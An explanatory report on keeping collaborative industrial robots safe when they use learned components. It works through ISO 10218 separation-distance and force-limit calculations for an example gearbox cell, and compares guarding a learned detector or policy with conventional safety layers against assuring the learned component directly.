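# Assuring the trustworthiness of learned components in collaborative industrial robots

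## What is a collaborative robot application, and how is it kept safe without learning?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that welds, lifts, screws or assembles in a factory. For most of their history, these arms have worked inside fences, and opening the gate stopped the machine. In a collaborative application, people and a moving robot share a workspace by design, with no fence between them. Speed limits, force limits, distance sensors and stop functions protect the people, and engineers specify and test all of these before production starts. Manufacturers now also want to add learned components, which are software trained on data, such as a neural network that finds people in a camera image. The case for trusting such an installation starts from the conventional measures, which work without learning.

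Firms remove the fence mostly for economic reasons. A dedicated, fenced line pays off when it makes the same part for years. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point to small batches of varied products, where a short set-up time matters more, and to small and medium-sized companies that could never afford a dedicated line. They cite operational studies in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with all-human work, and idle time by 85%. The 50% figure is a best case, but a much smaller reduction would still explain firms' interest.

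One example is a cell in which an arm assembles gearboxes beside a worker. The arm presses bearings and gears into a housing, while the worker feeds in parts, fits the seals and checks the result. A learned detector locates the worker from camera images, and a learned policy (a program that turns sensor readings into the next movement) proposes the arm's motions. For now, we leave out both learned parts, so a fixed program moves the arm and a conventional safety-rated sensor measures the worker's position.

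### Why a robot alone cannot be collaborative

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for these machines, ISO 10218, and issued new editions of both parts in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot alone, which counts as partly completed machinery because it has no tool or task yet. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation and places duties mainly on the integrator, the party that combines the robot, tool, sensors and workpieces into a working system.

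Neither part of the ISO standard uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO holds that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative, because the hazard depends on what the robot does and what it holds. In ISO's example, a small hot metal bolt is more harmful than a large box of paper tissues. In the gearbox cell, a lightweight arm with rounded edges becomes more dangerous when its gripper holds a steel gear with freshly cut teeth. Zanella and colleagues warn that firms that believe a robot sold as collaborative is safe as it comes tend to install too little protection.

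Until 2025, the detailed rules for shared workspaces were in a separate document, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. ISO has moved most of them into Part 2. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts chapter by chapter and found that some of the material changed status in the move. The formulas for the distance between person and robot went into Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims conformity has to follow it. The tables of contact limits (Annex M) and the method for measuring contact (Annex N) are informative, so they are guidance.

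### From hazards to safety functions

Work on a cell begins with a risk assessment. Part 2 of ISO 10218 refers the integrator to the method in ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The integrator defines the limits of the machine's use, lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, and decides which risks need reducing. To reduce them, the integrator first changes the design, then adds guards and protective devices, and only then turns to warnings and training. ISO 10218 adds a list of robot-specific items that the assessment must include. Hartmann and colleagues count 22 tasks on it, from commissioning and software integration to disposal, up from 10 in the 2011 edition. A new clause also requires the integrator to analyse which parts of a person's body could come into contact with moving parts, with how much force and pressure, and whether the person could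 get pinned.

In the gearbox cell, the ordinary cycle probably poses the least risk. The worker is more exposed when clearing a jammed bearing or lunging to catch a gear that slips from the gripper. An integrator can foresee the lunge even though nobody intends it, and ISO requires the assessment to cover this kind of foreseeable misuse.

Where a risk needs active control, the integrator assigns it to a safety function, which is a part of the control system's operation whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury. Examples are monitoring the arm's speed and the interlock that keeps a stopped robot from restarting by itself. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions on a scale of performance levels from a to e. Part 2 makes a specific edition of it binding, along with other documents listed in ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), the Slovak standards office's publication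 of Part 2. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years of continuous running) on average. A failure is dangerous if the function would not act when someone needed it; a fault that stops the robot unnecessarily only interrupts production. Designers usually reach level d with two independent channels that check each other, so that a single fault stops the robot.

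The required level depends on the robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of Part 1 creates a Class I for arms with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. Safety functions on these arms need only level b. All other robots are in Class II, and their safety functions need level d. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in Class II. The gearbox arm is in Class II because it moves at 1.0 m/s.

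A performance level grades only the reliability of a function that somebody has already specified. If the integrator sets the stopping distance too short but the control system enforces it reliably, the function still meets performance level d.

Many protective measures in a shared workspace end in a protective stop, which a safety function triggers automatically to protect a person. An emergency stop has to be triggered by a person, and a normal stop ends a task. After a protective stop, the motors may stay powered while another function, monitored standstill, checks that the arm does not move.

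### Hand guiding and the separation distance

Part 2 describes three ways for people and a moving robot to share a space. ISO/TS 15066 listed a fourth, a monitored stop whenever a person enters, but the 2025 edition treats monitored standstill as a safety function instead. In hand-guided control, one of the three, the worker steers the arm directly, typically by a handle near the tool, and the arm moves only on that command and within a monitored speed limit. This suits jobs such as positioning a heavy part, but is of little use in the gearbox cell, where the arm has to work by itself while the worker does something else.

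Speed and separation monitoring does fit. It slows or stops the robot so that the robot is at rest before a person can reach it. Everything then turns on how far away the stop has to begin. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the calculation from ISO/TS 15066, the one that Hartmann and colleagues now place in Annex L, as a plain sum:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_p$ is the protective separation distance, the shortest gap that the installation may allow between any person in the workspace and any hazardous moving part of the robot. When person and robot keep constant speeds until braking begins, the terms reduce to simple products. With a conventional sensor, the gearbox cell has these values:

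| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.10 s + 0.30 s) | 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.10 s | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while it brakes | measured stopping distance | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | property of the sensor | 0.20 m |
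| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty about the person's position | property of the sensor | 0.05 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | property of the robot | 0.02 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | sum | **1.16 m** |

The worker crosses the 1.16 m line at walking pace. For the next 0.10 s, the sensor and controller process the signal while the arm continues at full speed and covers 0.10 m. The arm then brakes to a stop in 0.30 s, within a further 0.15 m. During these 0.40 s, the worker comes 0.64 m closer. The remaining 0.27 m is needed because a hand may have been 0.20 m inside the field before the sensor detected it, and the two position measurements may have a combined error of 0.07 m.

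The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is a default for cells that do not measure how fast people move. It matches the walking speed in ISO 13855, the standard for placing sensors in front of ordinary machines. That standard's formula is shorter because ordinary machines stay in place. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the distance as approach speed times total stopping time, plus an intrusion allowance. The approach speed is 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. For a light curtain, the allowance in millimetres is 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. An allowance of 0.20 m therefore corresponds to a *d* of 39 mm, which detects a forearm reliably but not a finger. A scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor would need a larger allowance, because a worker can lean over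 the plane.

In the gearbox cell, every additional 0.10 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required separation, because the worker and the arm both keep moving. This is one way a learned detector affects the distance. Weak braking adds even more. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the reaction takes 60 ms longer than planned, braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance for sensing uncertainty grows by 0.10 m. Together, these changes increase the required separation by 0.956 m, to about 2.86 m. Braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase, because the robot travels further before it stops and the person has more time to walk. Someone standing 2.0 m away, who had been just outside the limit, is now 0.86 m inside it. The integrator therefore has to use bounds that hold even in bad conditions, since a distance calculated from typical values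 will sometimes be too short.

The same arithmetic can produce very short distances, which are worth checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) surveys sensors that sit on or near the robot and react within milliseconds. For a robot with a top speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm, it calculates a distance of 0.236 m, before any allowance for intrusion or for uncertainty in the person's position. The sum is correct, but the stopping distance seems inconsistent with the other figures, because a robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 ms travels 250 mm. With that value, the result would be 0.436 m.

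In production, the distance is usually implemented as two zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner supervises an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at nominal speed while the warning field is clear, slows linearly as a person crosses that field, and comes to a monitored stop when the person enters the protective field. If the gearbox cell had its protective boundary at 1.16 m and its warning boundary at 2.16 m, the arm would run at half its nominal speed with a worker at 1.66 m.

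Slowing or stopping the robot reduces output. To limit this loss, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replaced one large fixed stop zone with a sphere around each link of the arm. The system recalculated the radii every 0.1 s, so the spheres grew when the arm sped up and shrank when it slowed. Production still took 11% longer than with no safety interventions, but less time than under a conventional scheme that scales speed with distance. Integrators therefore have a commercial reason to want a shorter $S_p$.

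### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting assumes instead that the robot will sometimes touch a person. The integrator limits the robot so that contact stays below set thresholds of pain or injury. The thresholds in ISO/TS 15066 come largely from a University of Mainz project. According to Zanella and colleagues, its researchers pressed slowly on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. For impacts shorter than half a second, in which the body part can recoil, the specification permits at least twice the force and pressure.

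A force threshold becomes a speed limit in a few steps. Treat the robot as a mass $m_R$, the body part as a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. The robot arrives at speed $v$. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move together, and conservation of momentum fixes their common speed. The kinetic energy lost by then is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, with $\mu = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)$, and it now sits in the spring. A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal at the highest permitted force gives

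$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Where the limit is a pressure, the integrator can therefore double the permitted speed by using a blunter tool that doubles the contact area. Making the robot lighter helps less. For contact with a forearm, which the specification treats as having a mass of 2 kg, cutting the robot's effective mass from 10 kg to 5 kg raises the permitted speed by only 8%.

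Researchers dispute these limits on several grounds, including the data behind them. According to ISO/TS 15066 itself, its values rest on few experiments and may change. Later studies cited by Zanella and colleagues measured real impacts instead of slow pressing, distinguished the onset of pain from the most that people will tolerate, and reported how results varied across subjects, where the specification gives single numbers.

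The collision model is also in question. Zanella and colleagues object that the specification does not properly treat a clamped body part, which cannot recoil because a table or fixture is behind it. The specification adjusts the permitted force for slow or brief contact but does not change the masses. Clamping is equivalent to an infinite $m_H$ in the formula, and for the 10 kg robot and the forearm, that change alone cuts the permitted speed to 41% of its former value. ISO/TS 15066 also approximates the robot's effective mass as half the moving mass plus the payload. Experiments have shown that this is often too cautious, but in certain postures the true effective mass is higher than the approximation, so the calculated speed is too fast. The derivation's assumption of a perfectly inelastic collision, which earlier critics questioned, seems not to be a problem, because Zanella and colleagues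 show that nothing after the moment of peak compression affects the limit.

Despite these findings, the standard adopted the limits unchanged. The errors run in both directions, so an integrator cannot correct them with a general safety margin and does better to measure the actual contact. The errors matter less for the gearbox cell. Gear teeth concentrate force on a small area, which would greatly reduce the permitted speed, and Hartmann and colleagues judge that separation monitoring will often remain the better choice where a robot has to move fast. The cell therefore relies on its separation distance of 1.16 m.

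### Verification, validation and the safety case

Before anyone works beside the arm, the integrator must show that all this holds in the finished cell. Verification checks that the cell meets its specification, and validation checks that it is safe and fit for its use. Part 2 obliges the integrator to do both for every safety requirement. A long table in Annex H matches these requirements to methods such as inspection, measurement, functional tests and document review. The table was binding in 2011 but is now guidance.

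For separation monitoring, the most important measurements are stopping time and distance. Hartmann and colleagues report that robots without a built-in function to limit either one need stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, payload and extension. In the gearbox cell, the integrator would then move a test object into the field from several sides and check that the arm stops in time while holding its heaviest gear. The integrator would also cause faults, for instance by disconnecting one channel of the sensor, to confirm that each one stops the robot. Once the safety settings are correct, they need protection from unnoticed changes. The 2025 edition calls for checksums, short codes calculated from the settings, so that a later change to the 1.16 m would be detected.

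Power and force limiting requires physical contact tests. The integrator places an instrument where the body part would be, with a spring and damping material that imitate tissue. The integrator then runs the robot into it under worst-case conditions and compares the recorded force and pressure with the limits. The 2025 edition makes these measurements a separate requirement. They take time and special equipment, and their weakness is that the choice of where to measure depends on the integrator's experience. Hartmann and colleagues suggest using simulation to find the critical points, at first as a supplement to the measurements.

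The results go into the instruction handbook. *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, reminds buyers that the handbook has to explain the whole cell, its intended use and its limits. For a cell with separation monitoring, this includes stopping distances and the number of people the cell can accommodate.

Engineers can rely on a fairly small number of tests because the fixed program repeats the same movements, the stopping distance varies smoothly with speed and load, and the sensor's maker has stated what it detects and how quickly.

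A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the gearbox cell without learning, the central claim would be that the arm always stops before the worker can reach it. The evidence would be the risk assessment, the distance calculation, the measured stopping data and the performance level of the stop.

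## Where do learned components enter, and which safety assumptions do they break?

The gearbox cell has two learned components, the motion policy and the person detector. If the policy proposes a bad movement, separation monitoring can still stop the arm. But if separation monitoring relies on the detector for the worker's position and the detector misses the worker, the arm keeps moving.

### Three uses of AI around a safety function

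In January 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published Technical Report 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which classifies uses of AI that affect functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems and protective devices working correctly. The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function around it, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It offers guidance but sets no requirements.

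A person detector is part of the safety function if its output determines when the arm stops. So is a neural network that uses motor currents to detect contact between the arm and a person and then triggers a stop.

A learned policy can choose every movement of the arm and still stay outside the safety function, if a laser scanner and a protective stop, neither trained on data, enforce the separation distance. International guidance in 2020 offered little beyond this arrangement. *AI at work* (2021) notes that an earlier ISO/IEC report on AI trustworthiness dealt with safety-critical functions only by pointing to classic examples such as light barriers.

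When AI is used as a design tool, it runs before the robot moves. Hartmann and colleagues suggested using simulation to find the points where contact tests matter most, and a trained model could propose those points. Engineers can check each proposed point by ordinary means, but they are less likely to notice a dangerous point that the model left out, because testing the listed points will not reveal it.

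ISO/IEC add a finer scale of six usage levels. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), it runs from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where segregation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function. The hydrogen project placed its own model at level D. The model predicts how leaked gas will spread and informs the operators, but an independent system with conventional logic performs the emergency shutdown. At that level, developers may update the model while it is in use. The model would no longer qualify for level D if the shutdown depended on an operator reading the prediction correctly.

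The level therefore depends on how a component is used. The same person detector, with the same weights, could be at level D when it only helps plan the arm's next task and at A1 when it triggers the stop.

### Predicting when the safety function will slow the robot

A learned component can be useful without changing the safety function. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to predict how much a robot's safety function would slow it during the next task. The people who program a robot's tasks often cannot read its safety settings, which may be specific to the manufacturer and hidden from users, so the network learned their effect from records of the robot at work.

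The model predicted the robot's average speed, as a fraction of normal speed, over roughly the next 14 seconds, about the length of one task. Its inputs were the positions of the robot's tool and the worker, and where each was heading. Before each task, the software compared the predictions for all available tasks and picked the one with the least predicted slowdown. The safety function then slowed the arm exactly as before.

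The researchers tried this on a real arm that placed small boxes into one of four larger ones while a worker packed, inspected and refilled nearby. The arm stopped when the worker was within 0.6 m and reached full speed in steps once the worker was more than 1.6 m away. A camera tracked the worker, who pressed a button at the start of each operation so that the software knew the destination. Ninety minutes of recorded work were enough to train the network. The average time per task depended on how the robot chose the next box:

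| Choice of the next box | Full boxes replaced immediately | Boxes replaced once all were full |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 24.9 s |
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 27.1 s |
| Furthest from the worker | 24.5 s | 25.1 s |
| Least predicted slowdown | **18.6 s** | **20.2 s** |
| Network plus planning several tasks ahead | 20.3 s | 20.7 s |

Picking the box furthest from the worker barely helped, because the worker soon moved elsewhere. The network cut the time by 25% and 19% compared with random choice. These results come from one cell, and the 25% comes from a single run of about 25 minutes per method. Faroni and colleagues expect the method to work best where people repeat their tasks in much the same way.

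The most informative result for safety comes from a simulation in which the researchers trained a version of the network on safety zones that were 20% too large. The error only lengthened tasks, from 17.7 s to 19.3 s, which was still slightly faster than the 20.1 s for random choice. However, the network raised the real arm's average speed from 60% to 74% of normal, so the cell still relied on somebody having set the safety zones correctly.

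A companion study, *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025), shows why the same network would be a poor safety function. It trained several networks on 1,000 simulated runs of a similar task. One was a classifier that chose among the safety function's five speed steps (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%). Its mean squared error was 0.00033 when it had the worker's exact position and 0.0022 with 5 cm of noise added. Each wrong choice is off by at least one step (0.25) and so has a squared error of at least 0.0625, which means the classifier chose the wrong step in at most about 0.5% of samples without noise and 3.5% with it.

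At ten samples a second, a 3.5% error rate means one wrong speed about every three seconds on average. That is easily acceptable for scheduling, but not for a function that protects people. A second network, which estimated the speed directly, had somewhat smaller errors, although the study's text calls the classifier better. Recurrent networks, which are designed for sequences, did roughly ten times worse at predicting later speeds, probably because they had too little data. The researchers could learn this only by training the networks and checking the results, which is typical when developing learned components.

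### The assumptions that fail

The way learned components work conflicts with the usual proofs of safety when they are used inside a safety function. ISO/IEC observed in 2024 that the mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and that some expressly forbade it.

Conventional verification starts from a complete specification. The maker of a light curtain can state the smallest object it detects, and a tester can push a rod of that size through it. Nobody can specify how a worker looks in an image from every side and in every posture, so developers supply examples instead. The detector may fail on cases missing from those examples, and no document lists what is missing. More data may not solve this problem. ISO/IEC warn that further training on common cases can bias a model against rare but real ones. Thousands of extra images of a worker standing at the bench would do little to help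 the detector recognise a worker who crouches to pick up a dropped gear.

Reviewers also expect to trace each safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Training a neural network sets millions or billions of weights, and no reviewer can point to the ones that detect a crouching worker. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers cannot show that a property holds in all circumstances without understanding how the network works. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this still some way from what assurance needs.

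Learned components are also harder to repair. Functional-safety engineers distinguish random failures, such as a relay wearing out, from systematic ones, which have a definite cause and disappear only when somebody changes the design or the process behind it. A missed detection is usually systematic, since the same image and the same weights normally give the same result. In ordinary software, an engineer would find the faulty line, correct it and repeat the tests, but a network has no such line. If it misses crouching workers, its developers can retrain it with more images of them, but retraining also changes weights used for other postures and may cause new misses there. ISO/IEC list the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another among the problems of verification.

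Learned components also break the assumption that a component has a known failure rate. Manufacturers know how often relays and processors fail, and designers use those figures to reach performance level d. A detector's rate of missed detections has no comparable fixed value, because it depends on how often difficult scenes occur in a particular factory. Adding a second channel, the usual remedy, is also less effective here. Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 10,000. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same person only once in 100 million cases. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic, because some scenes are hard for every detector and nobody has a feasible way to prove independence. They accept that different detectors working together are generally more reliable than one, but it is difficult to say by how much.

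Finally, conventional testing depends on conditions in use resembling those in the test. The arm's stopping distance varies smoothly between the tested speeds, but image recognition results can change abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby point to image alterations that a person can't see but that completely change a network's output. Methods that guarantee against this have so far worked only for fairly simple systems. A detector may also meet conditions that nobody tested, such as new work clothes or low winter sun through a factory window.

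The problem grows if the robot continues to learn. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) identified a conflict with ISO's first detailed rules for shared workspaces, which were then still in draft. The draft required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be final before the risk assessment, but a robot that learns from demonstration acquires new tasks on the factory floor. A safe demonstration also doesn't guarantee that the robot will move safely. The paper cites a robot that learned to swing up a pendulum from a person but moved its hand quite differently, because its grip and hand differed from the person's. Freezing the weights before the safety assessment prevents further learning from changing the robot's behaviour, but the factory around it can still change.

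These assumptions fail more severely for some data-derived components than for others. A stopping-distance formula with two coefficients fitted to measurements is in a sense learned, but an engineer can read it, compare it with the physics of braking and bound its error. ISO/IEC accept that developers can show compatibility with functional-safety requirements when a known scientific relationship makes a model transparent and sufficiently complete. A neural network that detects people is not based on such a relationship. Where developers cannot directly show compliance with existing standards, ISO/IEC suggest selecting the properties the system needs and setting acceptance criteria for them at three stages of its realisation. A successor specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation.

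### What extra distance can absorb

An integrator can compensate for some weaknesses of a learned detector by starting the stop earlier. Faroni and colleagues note that the distances in ISO 10218-2 are lower bounds, which integrators have to enlarge to suit the perception system. Suppose the learned detector replaces the conventional sensor in the gearbox cell. Processing the images raises the reaction time from 0.10 s to 0.25 s, and the uncertainty about the worker's position grows from 0.05 m to 0.15 m. Everything else stays the same:

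| Term | Conventional sensor | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$, the person's movement | 1.6 m/s × 0.40 s = 0.64 m | 1.6 m/s × 0.55 s = 0.88 m |
| $S_r$, the robot's movement before braking | 1.0 m/s × 0.10 s = 0.10 m | 1.0 m/s × 0.25 s = 0.25 m |
| $S_s$, the robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| $C$, intrusion before detection | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$, uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m | 0.15 m |
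| $Z_r$, uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| $S_p$, protective separation distance | **1.16 m** | **1.65 m** |

The slower reaction accounts for 0.39 m of the 0.49 m increase and the poorer position estimate for the other 0.10 m. A circular protective field would now cover about twice the floor area, so the worker would stop the arm more often, which is a commercial cost. The safety argument still holds if 0.25 s and 0.15 m are true upper limits, because the stop then begins in time even when a report is late or slightly misplaced.

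The formula has no term for a missed detection. If a worker crosses the 1.65 m line undetected, the system receives no report and the arm continues at full speed. The two approach each other at up to 2.6 m/s, so contact could follow after 0.63 s. Doubling the distance to 3.30 m would only delay contact to 1.27 s, with the arm still moving. Every electronic part may be working, in which case a check for hardware faults would find nothing.

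A brief miss is less of a problem. If the integrator could prove that the detector never misses a person for longer than 0.3 s, that time would count as additional reaction time and add another 0.78 m to the separation distance. Learned detectors come with no such limit, and their lapses can be long. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other categories, so it never determined her path. In 5.6 seconds, a worker at the standard walking speed covers 9 m, which is more room than most cells have.

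The error rates people usually quote for detectors are also far higher than the required rate. If the worker enters the field 20 times an hour and the detector misses one entry in 1,000, it misses one every 50 hours on average. Most of those misses would hurt nobody, because the arm might be elsewhere. But to match the rate for level d, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the detector could miss no more than one entry in 20 million. An integrator who relies on the detector needs either a way to notice a miss as it happens, such as a runtime monitor, or a second means of protection that does not depend on the detector.

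### Guard the learned component or assure it?

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two responses, which they call the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. In the first, engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that they can assure by conventional means. In the second, which uses "trustworthiness" more narrowly than usual, they try to justify confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby's later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), describes the choice as "safe use of AI" versus "safe AI" and firmly supports safe use.

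Guarding is attractive because it requires little knowledge of the learned component. A guard only has to check the arm's current movement, whereas a proof about the arm's policy would have to cover every movement it could propose. Engineers can verify the guard like any other safety function, and developers can retrain the policy without invalidating that verification. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. They think similar "virtual cages" would suit many robots. A safety filter is a more flexible guard that changes a command only as much as a safety condition requires.

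They also advise changing the job if that makes a simple guard possible. For instance, a driverless shuttle on its own track does not need to recognise pedestrians. In the gearbox cell, the integrator might move the worker's inspection bench out of the arm's reach, so the worker has fewer reasons to enter the protective field.

However, a guard that takes the worker's position from the learned detector cannot account for a worker the detector misses. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate "assuredly guarded" systems, whose guards use no AI, from "unassuredly guarded" ones, whose guards depend on it. Self-driving cars, their main example, have trouble getting into the assured group because conventional software can form only a crude picture of a street. The case for guarding seems stronger in the gearbox cell, where a fixed scanner only has to detect that something has entered its field,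 without recognising what it is.

The first argument for assuring the learned component is that such scanners are crude. They stop the arm for a trolley as readily as for a person, and they cannot let a worker fit a seal on one side of the housing while the arm presses a bearing into the other. If a job requires people to work that close to the arm, the firm has to give up the job or find a better detector. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that more sophisticated perception could detect hazards earlier and more completely, and respond less abruptly. ISO/IEC likewise see AI in safety functions as a possible source of new ways to reduce risk, so ruling it out means giving up possible safety improvements as well as business.

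Supporters of this approach would adapt traditional engineering to learning. They would identify the hazards, write requirements for the detector, and collect enough good data for each hazard, including crouching workers, gloved hands and poor light. They would then train the network with well-established tools. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this as good practice but do not think it yet justifies relying on the trained detector. Even a guarantee that small changes to an image leave the output unchanged would not be enough, because a detector can give the same wrong answer every time. Their objection matters most where the permitted failure rate is very low, as it is for the stop in the gearbox cell.

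One installation can use both approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as a model. There, an operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds and so makes shutdowns rare, and the strong safety claim rests on a separate shutdown system. In the gearbox cell, the learned detector could slow the arm when the worker approaches, while the laser scanner stops it at 1.16 m regardless of the detector's output. A missed detection would then usually cause an abrupt stop and the loss of a few seconds of production. If the firm later removed the scanner because it kept stopping the arm for trolleys, the detector would become the safety function, and the arm could injure the worker after a missed detection.

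## Can a conventional safety layer contain a learned robot controller?

A conventional safety layer can stop a learned policy from driving the arm into a worker, provided the layer receives the worker's true position and the danger comes from the arm's movement. In the gearbox cell, the policy's proposed movements would reach the motors only through the layer, which would pass each one on, change it or replace it. Engineers can build this layer as a switch to a simpler controller, a set of responses computed from a risk model, or a filter that corrects each command.

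### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple one that engineers trust, often one that only stops the machine. A monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used this arrangement to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation. Developers want to do both with learned policies. The monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller, and in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) it does so once the system is safe and stable again.

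The switch has to come while the trusted controller can still prevent harm. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, ensure this by checking the stop before they allow the movement. On their test arm, the software (SARA shield) repeated these steps about 167 times a second:

1. Turn the policy's proposed action into an intended movement that lasts one control cycle.
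2. Add a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path.
3. Calculate all the space the arm could occupy until it is at rest, and all the space each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
4. If the two don't overlap, carry out the intended movement. Otherwise, carry out the braking manoeuvre from the last successful check.

The newest version also accepts an overlap if the arm would touch the person with too little energy to injure them. The arm starts at rest and begins a movement only when a verified stop follows it, so a verified stop is available in every cycle. This holds for any movement the policy proposes, however badly trained the policy is. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) therefore puts the shield between the robot and agents that learn by trial and error.

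The argument does depend on measurements of the person. Thumm and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the error and delay of these measurements, which a learned detector lacks. They also assume that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, so 1.6 m/s looks too low for a worker who grabs at a falling gear. In the clamping force tests, the researchers entered the person's position by hand. No measured force exceeded its limit, which supports their energy calculation but provides little evidence about whether the system would detect a real person in time.

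A switching design can also be too cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the untrusted controller can operate only within the region that engineers can prove safe for the trusted one. If the gearbox arm always brakes within 0.15 m but engineers can prove only that it brakes within 0.30 m, the monitor switches at least 0.15 m too early. Their architecture therefore recalculates the safe region during operation and chooses among several trusted controllers. In path-tracking tests for mobile robots, it maintained safety under injected faults and shielded a controller trained to imitate demonstrations.

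### Computing the responses from a risk model

Stopping everything is a crude response in a cell with several machines and hazards. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) studies a cell at a UK company where an operator, a fixed arm and a spot welder share a workbench. The existing cell made an emergency stop whenever a person approached the welder or reached into the workbench while the machines were active. The researchers wanted milder responses where these were enough, such as switching to power and force limiting if the operator reaches into the workbench while the arm is elsewhere.

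They computed the controller instead of writing it by hand. They first modelled the process as a Markov decision process, which lists the cell's possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each outcome. A state includes, for example, the positions of the arm and the operator, the range finder's reading and the current safety mode.

They then added the hazards. For an operator standing close to the active welder, they assumed that the range finder fails to detect the person 5% of the time, and that an accident follows in 20% of cases if the controller does not respond in time. They also gave each hazard possible responses and ways to resume work, with scores for disruption, nuisance and effort. A program called PRISM then searched for the best action in every state and checked properties such as whether the cell could still finish its production cycle.

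The researchers built up the model from one critical event to seven, and the largest version had about 21,700 states. Each search took less than a minute. The safety of the computed controller depended on the objective the engineers chose. When they optimised for good use of the safety responses, the calculated probability of getting from a detected hazard back to safety without an accident was 100% in six of the seven models and averaged 98% in the other. When they optimised for productivity, the average in the largest model fell to 72%, and an accident was certain from the worst starting state.

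These percentages also cover only hazards that the sensor has detected. Under the assumed figures, the range finder misses one approach in 20, and one in five of those ends in an accident. About one approach in 100 would therefore end in an accident however good the responses are. The researchers guessed the probabilities because they had no factory data. They also had not yet turned the controller into a program for the cell. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, add that engineers still have to test the generated code rigorously because the method involves several models and tools.

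The search sets the arm's decisions together with those of the safety controller, and Gleirscher and Calinescu note that the result is safe only relative to the decisions assumed for the operator, robot and welder. A learned policy may decide differently, so engineers would have to let the modelled arm take any available action and then find responses that work against the worst of those actions.

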